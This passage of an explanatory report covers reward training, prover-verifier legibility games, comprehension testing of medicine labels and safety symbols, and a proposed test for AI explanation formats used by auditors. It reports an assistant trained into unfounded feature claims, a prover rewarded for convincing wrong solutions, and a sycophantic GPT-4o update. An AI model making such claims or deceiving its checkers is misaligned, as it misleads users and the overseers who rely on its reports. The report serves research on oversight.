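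| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing on record | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When there was nothing on record, the share of answers that expressed uncertainty fell from 62.3% before training to 9.7% after it. Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim a feature that the product had as one that it lacked. Afterwards it was only 1.4 times as likely, so the claim had become very weak evidence that the product had the feature. The model's internal probabilities suggest that training changed what it reported more than how well it tracked the facts.

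### Training for shorter, better hedged or more checkable text

The simplest way to discourage long answers is to deduct points for length. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed on two of their three sets of preferences. On the third, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but AI judges preferred the answers from ordinary training 56% of the time. Balancing the human preference data by length removed the link between length and reward, but the new reward model predicted raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Another change to the data halved the correlation between length and reward without reducing accuracy.

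Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, h, before it calculates a score. They averaged these numbers for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference as the direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction:

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

Here p has length 1, and α sets how much to remove, so α = 1 removes all of it. The removal reduced the penalty on hedges in all five reward models and left their accuracy on a general benchmark at about 70%.

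They used the same method on stated confidence. A good reward model should favour "confidence: high" after right answers and "confidence: low" after wrong ones. The table shows, for each reward model, the correlation between the confidence level it favoured and whether the answer was right.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
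| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The full correction doubled the correlation for the first model but removed most of it for the other two, where the preference for high confidence had been informative. A developer would have to tune the correction for each reward model. These tests also measured only the reward, so they don't show how a system trained on it would word its answers.

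Rewarding correctness alone can also make explanations harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training continued.

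The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover earned rewards in one role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the other for wrong solutions that did. In each new round, the researchers trained the verifier on a mixture that included the prover's latest misleading solutions. Ideally, the verifier would eventually accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one.

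Over the training rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. The deceptive ones seemed to become harder for people to catch, although that evidence comes from a flawed pilot study. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The training needed problems with known answers and a verifier of suitable size. It became unstable with a very small verifier and produced hard-to-read solutions with one as large as the prover.

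*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid the tax. One model solves the problem, and a second learns to translate the solution into a form that is easy to check. Legibility improved without any loss of accuracy, but nobody has yet tested the translations on people. As with summaries of hidden reasoning, an overseer would be reading a second model's account and would need to know that it was faithful to the original.

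### The same template after an update

An organisation can approve the format of an explanation, but the model still writes the text. Rathi and colleagues gave three models the same examples of hedged and confident answers to imitate. Strongly worded answers were wrong 15% of the time for GPT-4o, 39% for a large Llama 3.1 model and 49% for a small one. An overseer who had learned how far to trust "I am certain" from GPT-4o's answers would trust the Llama models far too much.

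Those were different models, but an update to a single model can also change its wording. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. When a user said he felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." The direction of such changes is hard to predict. A developer who replaces an old reward model with a newer one may find that explanations go from padded to too short. A word limit would control the length of explanations but not their persuasiveness.

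Readers' habits can also outlast the model version that formed them. In another experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people answered 50 trivia questions with an AI's help and learned after each one whether they had made the right decision. For one group, the AI gave five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 questions. Its wording was reliable for the remaining 30, but people made the right decision on only 86% of them. A group that saw reliable wording throughout averaged 97%. An update that improves a model's hedges may therefore take time to help overseers who learned from the old version.

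An organisation should therefore approve a format only for the model version it tested, and test again after each update. The parts that the model doesn't write are more stable. For example, a passage that a search method copies from a statute has the same wording whichever model version wrote the answer.

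## How comprehension of labels, leaflets and instructions is tested

Medicine regulators already require companies to test texts on readers before using them, and to test again after a substantial change. Standards bodies have similar tests for the symbols on machines and warning signs. These protocols specify who takes the test, what questions they answer, how to mark the answers and how many must be right.

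### Over-the-counter medicines in the United States

Someone who buys a medicine without a prescription may have only the label to go by. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) advises companies on how to test whether people understand it. The company first lists its communication objectives, the specific things the label must get across, such as the dose or who must not take the drug. The objectives with the greatest medical consequences are primary. Before the study, the company sets a target for the share of readers who must understand each primary objective. The FDA prescribes no single figure, but more serious consequences justify a higher target. Less critical messages, such as advice to keep exercising, are secondary and need no target.

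The readers come from the general public, whether or not they want the drug. They include people with limited literacy, roughly in proportion to their share of the adult population. The company has to measure literacy with a short reading test, because years of schooling don't reliably indicate it. Readers see a label as close as possible to the final one and may look at it while they answer questions.

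Many of the questions describe a situation. One of the FDA's examples gives the age and weight of a woman's son and asks how many teaspoons he should have. Another asks whether it is okay for John, who has diabetes, to take the drug, and then asks why. Without the follow-up, readers could answer correctly by guessing. If 70% of people understood a label and the rest guessed, about 85% would get the yes-or-no question right.

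Other questions give away the answer. If a question says that Joe got a rash, stopped taking the drug and saw his doctor, most people will say he did the right thing, so the FDA recommends asking what Joe should do about his rash. It also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice option when that is the correct answer, because people who don't know the answer will choose it as the responsible thing to do. The company decides in advance how to mark answers and records them word for word.

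To pass, the label must score above its target on every primary objective. To allow for chance, the lower limit of each score's 95% confidence interval must also be above the target.

### Applying a label to oneself

People can understand a warning without realising that it applies to them. In *The Familiar OTC Drug Facts Label*, Richardson, who runs a company that tests labels, gives the example of erectile dysfunction drugs, which men must not combine with nitrates. A man might repeat that warning perfectly and not know that his heart medicine is a nitrate. Richardson points out that the label has to explain what nitrates are as well as warn about them.

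The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) describes a separate test of whether people can apply a label to their own health. People read the label, answer a question such as "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" and explain their answer. The researchers ask about medical history last, because asking about diabetes first, for example, would direct people to the diabetes warning. They then check each answer against the person's history and, if necessary, a physical examination or laboratory test.

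The result depends heavily on which decisions the company counts. Here are invented figures for 400 people:

| | Drug is suitable | Drug is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to take it | 350 | 30 |
| Chose not to take it | 10 | 10 |

Overall, 90% of people decided correctly, and the drug was suitable for 92% of those who chose it. But 30 of the 40 people who should have avoided the drug chose it, a false acceptance rate of 75%. The first two figures are still high because the drug suited most people. The FDA allows any of these three measures as the main result, depending on the greatest concern, but the company must choose before the study starts. The company can also recruit extra people for whom the drug is unsafe.

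Some wrong decisions are reasonable. If a drug is for people aged 55 and over, a 54-year-old might choose it because she knows the limit and will turn 55 within a month. The company may count her decision as correct if it listed this exception beforehand. It must report each such case individually for the FDA to check, because generous exceptions could easily raise the score.

Merck applied three times, in 2000, 2005 and 2007, to sell the cholesterol drug Mevacor without a prescription. Each time, the FDA's advisers doubted that people could judge whether they needed it. Merck added panels of information around the standard label, but according to Richardson, the FDA still found that consumers could not correctly decide whether the drug was suitable for them. People cannot feel their own cholesterol level, so they could understand the label and still not know whether they needed the drug.

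### Leaflets in Europe

European law requires companies to consult patients about medicine leaflets but does not prescribe a method. The European Commission described one in its January 2009 readability guideline, which the Kosovo Medicines Agency (2025) has republished. Croatia's regulator, HALMED, still refers companies to that guideline in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026).

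An interviewer sits with one person at a time for no more than 45 minutes and asks 12 to 15 questions about a full-colour copy of the leaflet. The questions follow a different order from the leaflet and use different words, so that nobody can answer by matching phrases. The person has to find the relevant passage and then explain it in their own words, and the interviewer notes where they get lost. The participants should resemble the patients the leaflet is for. They should include people who find written information difficult and exclude doctors, nurses and pharmacists.

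After a pilot with three to six people, the company tests the leaflet on groups of ten people who have not taken part before, and revises it between groups. Once a group does well enough, another ten new people test the same version.

A leaflet passes if 90% of participants can find the information and 90% of those can show that they understand it. That is 81% of all participants, which the Commission translates into 16 out of 20. The leaflet must meet this standard on every question, so a company cannot offset a badly understood warning with an easy question about storage. But the 16 can be different people for each question, so even with only five questions, each of the 20 participants could get one wrong and the leaflet would still pass.

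The company normally tests one language version and then translates it. Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor (2015), in *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates*, found that the wording of headings had different effects in different languages, and they recommend testing translations of the leaflet template separately.

### Safety symbols and critical confusions

To test a symbol, researchers ask people what it means and what they should do when they see it. IIID's *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), written for a redesign of American safety symbols, requires specific answers. For a picture of a hand in a machine, it rates "gears and hand" and "be careful" as poor answers, while a good answer mentions the danger from moving gears and the need to keep your hand away. CPSC's *Gathering Consumer Feedback on Warning Symbols*, a plan by the US consumer safety regulator for a study with 80 people,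 adds a third question about what could happen if someone ignored the symbol.

The American standard, ANSI's *Criteria for Safety Symbols* (2017), requires that 85% of people recognise a symbol. The IIID protocol, which quotes a draft of the standard, also allows no more than 5% of answers to be critical confusions, which are misreadings that would lead the reader to do the opposite of what is safe. For example, a crossed-out pregnant woman on a medicine packet means that pregnant women must not take the medicine, but someone could think that the medicine prevents pregnancy.

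The percentage of correct answers doesn't show how many people dangerously misunderstand a symbol. Suppose 88 out of 100 people understand each of two symbols. For the first symbol, the other 12 say they don't know what it means, and may ask someone. For the second, nine of the 12 believe the opposite of what it means. Both symbols meet the 85% threshold, but the second has almost twice as many critical confusions as the draft allows.

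Some messages may never reach 85%. The IIID protocol gives the examples of radiation, biohazards and lasers, which are unfamiliar to most people and hard to draw. ANSI says its 1998 revision committee replaced or deleted symbols that had failed, and moved borderline ones to an annex. The committee also discouraged multiple-choice tests, because a list of possible answers limits the mistakes people can make. ANSI has since published a 2022 edition.

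The international method, in ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2014), is similar. Each person sees no more than 15 symbols and only one version of each. They get a note or photograph showing where they would find the symbol, and they write "Don't know" if they cannot think of a meaning. ISO lets the committees that adopt symbols set the minimum score. Work on a revision began in June 2025, according to *Graphical symbols*, a web page by DIN, the German standards body.

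Researchers often cite an ISO pass mark of 67%, but they disagree about its source. *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* attributes it to ISO 3864, a standard on safety signs, while *Pictograms for safer medication handling by health care workers* attributes a mark of 66.7% to the test method. Of the 22 signs that the fiberboard workers judged, 13 met the 67% pass mark, but only five met the stricter mark of 85%. The sign for toxic material was understood by 22.5% of the workers.

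Testers also have to decide which answers count as correct. In research by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, five judges set the criteria for a correct answer and three checked people's answers against those criteria. The researchers used ISO's categories, which separate blank answers and "I do not know" from answers that mean the opposite of the correct one.

The result of a comprehension test can depend on who takes it. *Introducing the pictogram-based ocular motor and visual-perceptual symptom scale* tested ten pictures of visual disturbances, such as double vision, on 112 specialists and 62 other people. All ten pictures reached 85% comprehension among the specialists, but among the others only three did, while five reached 67% but not 85%, and two reached neither. These people only had to match pictures to descriptions, which is easier than explaining a picture unaided.

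### How many readers a claim needs

If 20 out of 20 people understand a warning, the share of all readers who understand it could still be well below 100%. Statisticians express this with a lower bound. When all n readers are right, the one-sided 95% lower bound L solves Lⁿ = 0.05, so:

L = 0.05^(1/n)

If all 20 readers in a test understand the warning, the lower bound L is 86%, because a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time if fewer than 86% of all readers understood it. The FDA's rule allows a chance of only 2.5%, which lowers the bound to 83%, so even a perfect score from 20 people would fail to meet an 85% target.

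The table gives exact bounds for several results. The third is the lowest score that *Evaluation of pharmaceutical pictogram comprehension among adults in the Philippines* accepted as meeting ANSI's 85% threshold.

| Correct answers | Score | One-sided 95% lower bound | Lower limit under the FDA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 60% | 56% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 86% | 83% |
| 45 of 52 | 87% | 76% | 74% |
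| 135 of 150 | 90% | 85% | 84% |
| 189 of 210 | 90% | 86% | 85% |

If 90% of the readers in a study answer correctly, the company needs about 150 readers to support a claim that at least 85% of all readers understand, or about 210 under the FDA's rule. It should plan for more, because even if 90% of all readers understand, about half of samples will score below 90% by chance. A study needs roughly 370 readers for an 80% chance of passing under the FDA's rule on one objective. With five objectives, each with an independent 80% chance of passing, the label would meet all its targets only 33% of the time.

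A large sample can also hide a group that does badly. If 50 of 370 readers have limited literacy and only half of them understand a warning, the overall score is still 90% as long as 308 of the other 320 understand it. The FDA therefore wants studies to include enough people with limited literacy to assess their results separately.

The European rule of 16 out of 20 is lenient on each question. If only 70% of all readers could answer a question, the leaflet would still pass on it 24% of the time. Repeated rounds make a good result by chance more likely. In a group of ten, eight or more would get such a question right 38% of the time. If the company tested three groups without improving the leaflet, at least one group would do this well 76% of the time. The second group of ten is a useful safeguard because the company did not select it for its good result.

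Yet the same rule is strict when applied to the whole leaflet. If 90% of readers could answer each of 15 questions, and success on one question were unrelated to success on another, only about half of such leaflets would pass all 15.

Small groups are much better at finding faults than at proving that there are none. If a passage confuses one reader in five, it will confuse at least one person in a group of ten 89% of the time. The US government's *Plain Language Guide Series* recommends only six to nine interviews to find faults. Participants explain each section in their own words, and the writer revises whatever they misunderstand.

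Tests for critical confusions need larger samples because these confusions are rare. If none of 20 people misreads a warning dangerously, up to 14% of all readers might still do so. A test needs 59 people with no critical confusions to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%.

### Testing jurors

Researchers who study jury instructions have no agreed pass mark or standard test. The Scottish Government's review lists seven methods: statements to agree or disagree with, multiple-choice questions, short answers, paraphrasing the instruction, applying it to a new case, giving a verdict, and justifying that verdict.

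Each method measures something slightly different. People can guess the answer to an agree/disagree or multiple-choice question. A paraphrase rules out guessing, but someone with a good memory can repeat an instruction without understanding it, and someone who understands it may explain it badly. Deciding a new case requires a juror to use the rule, but the verdict can be right for the wrong reason. A justification shows more of the juror's thinking, but the juror may have invented it after deciding.

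Baguley, Masser and McKimmie (2020), in *Re-evaluating how to measure jurors' comprehension and application of jury instructions*, object that existing tests give different estimates of how much jurors understand. Scores for standard instructions varied widely in the jury experiments described earlier, though the tests, readers and instructions all differed. They also argue that researchers have inferred, rather than directly examined, whether jurors apply instructions. Fictional cases, such as the ones Severance and Loftus used, show that people can apply a rule when asked, but not whether jurors use it while arguing about a real defendant.

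Testing jurors days after a trial also makes the results hard to interpret. In one of the largest field experiments, jurors received a questionnaire to complete at home, and many completed it several days after the trial. None of the aids being tested, including note-taking and written instructions, improved their scores. The Scottish Government points out that the aids may have been useless, or the jurors may have forgotten the trial. Tests of medicine leaflets avoid this problem by letting people keep the text in front of them, which is realistic for a leaflet but not for an instruction that a judge reads aloud.

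The jury instructions used in experiments are also far shorter than a real judge's summing-up. The longest in one review was 936 words, or about six minutes of speech.

### Readability formulas and ratings

A readability formula costs almost nothing because it needs no readers. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, one of the most common, estimates the American school grade required to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

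The FDA recommends writing labels at a fourth- to fifth-grade reading level, and no higher than eighth. Richardson applied a readability formula to the labels of drugs that had moved from prescription to over-the-counter sale since 2001. The labels averaged a grade level of 7.0, but about a quarter were at ninth-grade level or above.

A readability score can alert a writer to long words and sentences, but it does not measure meaning. "Take less of this drug if you feel sick" and "Take more of this drug if you feel sick" have the same score, and shuffling the words in either sentence would not change it. A writer can also improve the score by splitting sentences or deleting a necessary exception. A company cannot learn from the score whether a person with diabetes will recognise that a drug is unsafe for her.

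Asking readers to rate a text is not much better. Jurors' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to what they could explain, and people are also poor judges of how a warning affects them. *Safety Signs & Labels* (Young, Frantz and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment in which 37 people mixed what they thought were hazardous chemicals beneath a sign about gloves and goggles. None of them looked at the sign before starting work. Afterwards, they rated how likely the sign would be to make them wear the equipment, and the average was 87.6 out of 100 for a sign with an orange background and the word "WARNING", and 69.1 for plain text.

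Ratings may still help to choose what to test. In the method described in ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2001), at least 50 people in each of two or more countries estimated what percentage of the population would understand each version of a symbol. A version with a high enough average could be adopted without testing whether people actually understood it. The 2014 edition contains only the comprehension test. *Exploring the Use of Pictograms in Privacy Agreements* used estimates mainly to filter symbols. It rejected those below 47%, accepted those above 87%, and kept the ones in between for a comprehension test. This saves the effort of testing the worst symbols, but accepting the best ones untested assumes that people can judge what others will understand.

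### From passing a test to safe use

The FDA states that label comprehension results do not predict how people will actually use a drug. A company needs an actual use study to learn that. The FDA gives a similar warning about self-selection. ISO's 2001 edition also warned that people who understand a sign may still ignore it.

Test participants pay more attention than most customers do, because they sit in a quiet place with a text and someone asks them about it. Young and colleagues describe a different kind of experiment, in which 84 people set up an office that included a filing cabinet. Neither drawer would open until they removed a warning label, which told them to load the bottom drawer first. Although 82 people noticed the label, only 57% read any of it, and nobody read it all. Fourteen people loaded the bottom drawer first, but ten of those had not read the label, so at most four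 can have done so because of it. If 90% of readers understand a warning but only 57% of people read it, only about half of people understand it.

Motivation also affects whether people follow a sign. Young and colleagues report that 10% of racquetball players wore eye protection when a sign told them to, whether the sign was plain or had a symbol and a signal word in the ANSI style. The players may well have understood the sign and decided goggles were not worth the trouble. Compliance was easier in a study of 4,620 people approaching a building with scaffolding over some of its doors. A sign directing them to the centre door significantly increased the share who avoided the scaffolding, and plain text worked as well as the ANSI style.

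These experiments compared layouts, not texts that had passed a comprehension test with texts that had failed one, so they did not measure how much safety improves when readers understand a text better. But they show that a warning can fail for reasons a comprehension test would not detect.

A company can also write its text to suit the test. The Commission forbids trivial questions, but the company defines the key information and may run its own interviews. If it knows the 15 questions in advance, it can improve the 15 passages that answer them and neglect the rest. The FDA's method leaves a similar gap, because companies need not test messages outside the communication objectives. However, the FDA offers to review a company's plan before the study, and its reviewers may notice a missing objective.

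Requiring tests does not seem to have been enough to make European medicine leaflets easy to understand. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that the European Commission concluded that the leaflets' language is often too complex and that older people and those with limited literacy fare worst. Some of these leaflets may not have been tested, since the requirement covers medicines authorised after October 2005 and lets companies reuse results from similar leaflets. Others will have passed with 16 of 20 test readers succeeding.

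## A comprehension test for explanation formats used in audits

European law requires companies to consult patients about medicine leaflets. The main rules on AI explanations use words similar to those in the leaflet law, such as "clear" and "comprehensible", but none requires anyone to test an explanation on its readers.

### What the rules require

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with what people should be able to understand about high-risk systems. *Article 13* requires these systems to come with instructions that are "accessible and comprehensible to deployers", the organisations that use them. Where applicable, the instructions must include information that helps deployers interpret the output. *Article 14* requires the systems to enable overseers to understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to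 rely on a system too much. *Article 86* gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including what part the AI system played.

| Article | Applies from |
|---|---|
| 13 and 14, for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
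| 86 | 2 August 2026 |

Articles 13 and 14 would have applied to the Annex III uses from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its original date. The effect of Article 86 before December 2027 is uncertain because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply.

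Awareness of automation bias is a weak standard, since an overseer can know about the bias and still accept most wrong answers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the broader aim of Article 14, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. How to check compliance is still an open question, but testing overseers' decisions would fit Article 14's aim better than testing what they know about bias.

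Data protection law already gives people a right to some explanations. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in case C-203/22 that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, quotes the ruling as requiring the "procedure and principles actually applied" to be explained in a concise and intelligible form. Under this ruling, an explanation must therefore be both faithful and understandable.

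The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Under these principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs, the intended readers should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. The principles are voluntary and don't set a pass mark or require a test with readers.

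A test could still become normal practice in Europe without a new law. The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 13 and 14, and the Commission could describe a test in them, as it did for medicine leaflets.

### What happens when developers follow a policy

*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a written policy leads developers to explain AI systems well. The 194 participants were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, and most had some experience in the field. Each spent about eight hours on two explanations for a hypothetical device that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. One described the device in general, and the other described a single patient's result.

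In the first experiment, 124 students received the policy as guidance and assessed their own compliance. Some saw only one sentence that asked for clear, accessible explanations in plain language, while others also saw a detailed list of requirements. The policy's stated purpose also varied. Neither the level of detail nor the stated purpose made much difference, and students often claimed to have complied when they obviously had not.

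In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed list, and their grades depended on following it. They met more of the requirements, but only 20% reported which personal data the device used, and only 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. The explanations were hardly any easier to understand. The researchers judged that 86% of the explanations of a patient's result required knowledge of machine learning, compared with 88% in the first experiment.

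Almost half of the explanations for individual patients highlighted areas of the eye image without describing what those areas meant. One student printed a row of numbers showing how much each pixel along the top edge had influenced the result. Only four of the individual explanations met the policy's requirement of an eighth-grade reading level. But enforcing the policy led more students to explain how the device fitted into a clinic's work, especially in the general explanations.

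The two experiments took place in different semesters, and the researchers told students who the readers would be only in the second, so the effect of grading is not entirely clear. The quality ratings came from Nahar and colleagues, not from nurses or patients. The researchers had interviewed both groups but acknowledge that they may have been more critical than ordinary users. The detailed policy asked for evidence that the documentation was effective but did not say that the evidence had to come from readers, so a student could satisfy the grader without finding out whether any patient understood the page.

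Asking patients to rate the page would not have shown whether they understood it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 94 members of the public and 69 medical students read explanations of a calculator that estimates cancer risk. Both groups felt they understood a text explanation from a simpler method better than a chart from a more complicated one. The average ratings were 6.55 and 5.62 out of 10 for the public, and 6.73 and 6.18 for the students. Participants then chose which of four descriptions gave the correct meaning of the percentages. Neither group did significantly better with the simpler method, and most results were close to guessing. This comparison combined the simpler method's text and chart versions, so it can't rule out a benefit from text alone, but the ratings did not show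 that people understood.

### Matching the test to the use

An organisation should first decide what its auditors will use the explanations for. If the auditors will accept or reject answers, the organisation needs an application test, in which auditors judge real cases that include wrong answers.

If the auditors will make claims about the system's future behaviour, the organisation needs a simulation test that includes some altered cases where the system's answer changes and some where it doesn't. A format can pass an application test and fail a simulation test, so the approval should name the use the organisation tested.

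Paraphrasing is best for finding faults in a draft. If six auditors restate a sample explanation in their own words and two take "income not verified" to mean that the applicant has no income, the writer knows which phrase to fix.

Language models can help narrow 20 possible formats to two or three, but they should not decide which one passes, because they make few of the specific mistakes that people make.

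### The gate

A gate is a test that a format must pass before anyone relies on it. The sequence below is a proposal, and most of its parts come from existing tests of labels, leaflets and symbols.

| Step | Existing practice | Proposed addition for AI explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix what is under test | Companies test a near-final label | Fix the format, the model version and its instructions |
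| 2. List what readers must understand | Label tests have communication objectives, and symbol tests count critical confusions | Choose objectives that apply to every explanation in the format |
| 3. Recruit readers | Participants resemble the eventual users | Recruit the auditors who will use the format, with their usual files and time limits |
| 4. Choose cases | Self-selection tests can include extra people for whom a drug is unsafe | Include enough of the system's wrong answers |
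| 5. Compare | Many experiments on explanations have an answer-only group | Compare with both the answer alone and the current format |
| 6. Set limits | Companies set targets before a label study | Limit false acceptance, lost correct acceptance, poor prediction and confidence in wrong answers |
| 7. Retest | Companies retest leaflets after substantial changes | Retest after any change to the model or its instructions |

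Because the model writes new text each time, the organisation has to test a sample of explanations and assume that later ones will be similar. It should generate the sample exactly as the system will in actual use, and keep the clumsy explanations. If someone picks the best of several explanations for each case, the test result applies only to explanations picked that way.

Communication objectives for a drug label are facts about one drug, but those for an explanation format have to be more general. A bank might require that auditors can identify the fact an answer depends on, anything the model could not verify, and which sentences come from the bank's rules rather than from the model. Each objective needs its own question about each test case. One critical confusion would be mistaking a model's justification for its answer for an independent check. Another would be concluding that a factor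 had no influence because the explanation does not mention it. Either could lead an auditor to approve a decision that needs investigation.

The wrong answers should be mistakes the system has actually made, including the most damaging kinds. Planted errors are easier to collect but may be easier to spot, especially if the explanation still supports the original answer. Specialists should decide which answers are right before the test, and either leave out cases they disagree on or report them separately.

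Palod and colleagues explain why a large share of the system's answers must be wrong. If a system is nearly always right, readers who trust everything make few mistakes, and every format appears to work. In their experiment, four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, which allowed a direct comparison between formats. The researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set so that the result depended less on a few problems. They chose readers who could not solve the problems, to isolate the effect of the explanation. A gate for audit formats has a different purpose, so auditors who will have the case file at work should also have it in the test.

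The organisation should assign auditors to the formats at random and use the same cases for every format. It should not tell them how many answers are wrong, since people who expect many errors will probably reject more answers. The answer-only group shows whether explanations help at all, and the group with the current format shows whether a change is worthwhile.

The format needs to be retested after a new model version, a change to the instructions or a translation, and before a different group of auditors starts to use it. It should also be retested if the system starts to make a new kind of error, even if nobody has announced a change. A supplier can update a model without warning, so the contract should require notice. Running a small set of old cases every week can reveal unreported changes in the explanations' length or hedging.

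### Setting the limits

No regulator has set limits for AI explanations. The figures below only illustrate how an organisation could set its own, based on the harm each mistake would cause.

| Measure | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|
| False acceptance | Upper bound no higher than 20% |
| Correct acceptance | At most 10 percentage points lower than with the current format, after allowing for chance |
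| Prediction of behaviour | Significantly more accurate than without the explanation |
| Confidence in wrong answers | Average no higher than with the answer alone |

The second limit is necessary because a format alarming enough to make auditors reject everything would easily meet the first. The third applies only if auditors will use the explanations to predict the system's behaviour.

To measure confidence, the organisation asks auditors how likely each answer is to be right. It should average these ratings over all the wrong answers, not only the ones auditors accepted. If a better format helps auditors reject the wrong answers they had doubts about, the few they still accept will be the most convincing, so average confidence in accepted wrong answers could rise even though the format has helped.

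The prediction limit may need a separate and larger study. If auditors predict 60% of outputs correctly without explanations and 70% with them, a study needs about 60 auditors in each group, each making eight predictions, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This allows for some similarity among one auditor's predictions, as in the next example. Detecting the two-point gain that Hong and Roth found in people would require thousands of predictions.

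Requiring a format to meet every limit protects against approving a bad one, but good formats will sometimes fail by chance. The organisation can reduce this risk by testing more auditors. It should not relax a limit after seeing the results.

### A format that narrowly fails

Suppose a bank tests a new format for explaining loan decisions. Twenty-five auditors each judge eight right and eight wrong answers, in random order. They accept a wrong answer in 30 of 200 cases, or 15%. The limit is 20%, so the format appears to pass comfortably.

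The bank also has to allow for chance. An approximate one-sided 95% upper bound is:

upper bound = p + 1.645 × √(D × p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the acceptance rate, 0.15, and n is the number of judgements, 200. D is the design effect, which allows for similarities between judgements by the same person. If all 200 judgements were independent, D would be 1 and the upper bound would be 19.2%, just within the limit.

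But some auditors accept answers more readily than others, so eight judgements from one auditor are less informative than one judgement from each of eight auditors. Rago and colleagues give the usual formula:

D = 1 + (m − 1) × r

In this formula, m is the number of judgements per person and r is the correlation between them. With eight judgements and a correlation of 0.1, D is 1.7. The 200 judgements then count as only about 118 independent ones, the upper bound rises to 20.4%, and the format fails.

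The true rate may still be below 20%, but the bank has not shown that it is. If the auditors had accepted one fewer wrong answer, the upper bound would have been 19.8% and the format would have passed. With a correlation of 0.2, which Rago and colleagues assumed for their own study, the bound for 30 acceptances would be 21.4%. The calculation method also affects the bound. When the judgements are independent, an exact method gives about 19.8% instead of 19.2%. The bank therefore has to decide before the test how it will estimate the correlation and calculate the bound.

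The new format may still be better than what the bank has. Suppose a second group of 25 auditors sees only the answers and accepts 60 of 200 wrong ones. The new format's rate is 15 points lower, and after allowing for chance in the same way, the difference is at least 6 points. A third group uses the current format and accepts 180 of 200 right answers, compared with 176 for the new one. The new format's rate is 2 points lower here, and plausibly as much as 9, which is within the limit of 10. So the new format is probably an improvement, but the bank hasn't yet shown that the format is safe enough by the bank's own standard.

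The bank could revise the format or run a new test with more auditors. It should not add a few auditors at a time and stop as soon as the bound falls below 20%, because that would give a bad format many chances to pass. If the true rate of false acceptance is 15%, the format has a little less than a 50% chance of passing a test with 25 auditors, and the bank needs about 70 auditors to raise that chance to 80%. If the true rate is 10%, the format has about a 95% chance of passing with 25 auditors. Improving the format can therefore cost less than testing a mediocre format on more people.

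The calculation also assumes that the test covers a good variety of errors. If all 25 auditors judged the same eight wrong answers, one obvious mistake would lower every auditor's acceptance rate, and the formula would not account for this. The bank should draw each auditor's cases from a much larger set and check how much the result depends on particular cases.

### Estimating the most an explanation could add

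Before it pays for any of this, an organisation can estimate whether an explanation could make enough difference to matter. Guo and colleagues provide a method based on three scores for a decision:

- R∅, the best average score without looking at individual cases, for instance by accepting every answer.
- R_X, the best possible average score for someone who makes ideal use of everything in the case file.
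- R_A, the best average score for someone who sees only the decisions that people make without the explanation.

The most that any explanation could add is R_X − R∅. If people already make good decisions, an explanation can add less, and the relevant figure is R_X − R_A. Neither figure depends on how good the explanation is, so the organisation can calculate both before anyone writes an explanation, though it needs past cases with known outcomes to do so.

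For example, suppose a model gets 5 of every 100 loan decisions wrong. If an auditor rejects a correct decision, colleagues spend an hour redoing it, and if she accepts a wrong one, the bank later spends 20 hours fixing it. Without explanations, auditors accept 90% of the correct decisions and 30% of the wrong ones.

| How the bank decides | Cost per 100 decisions |
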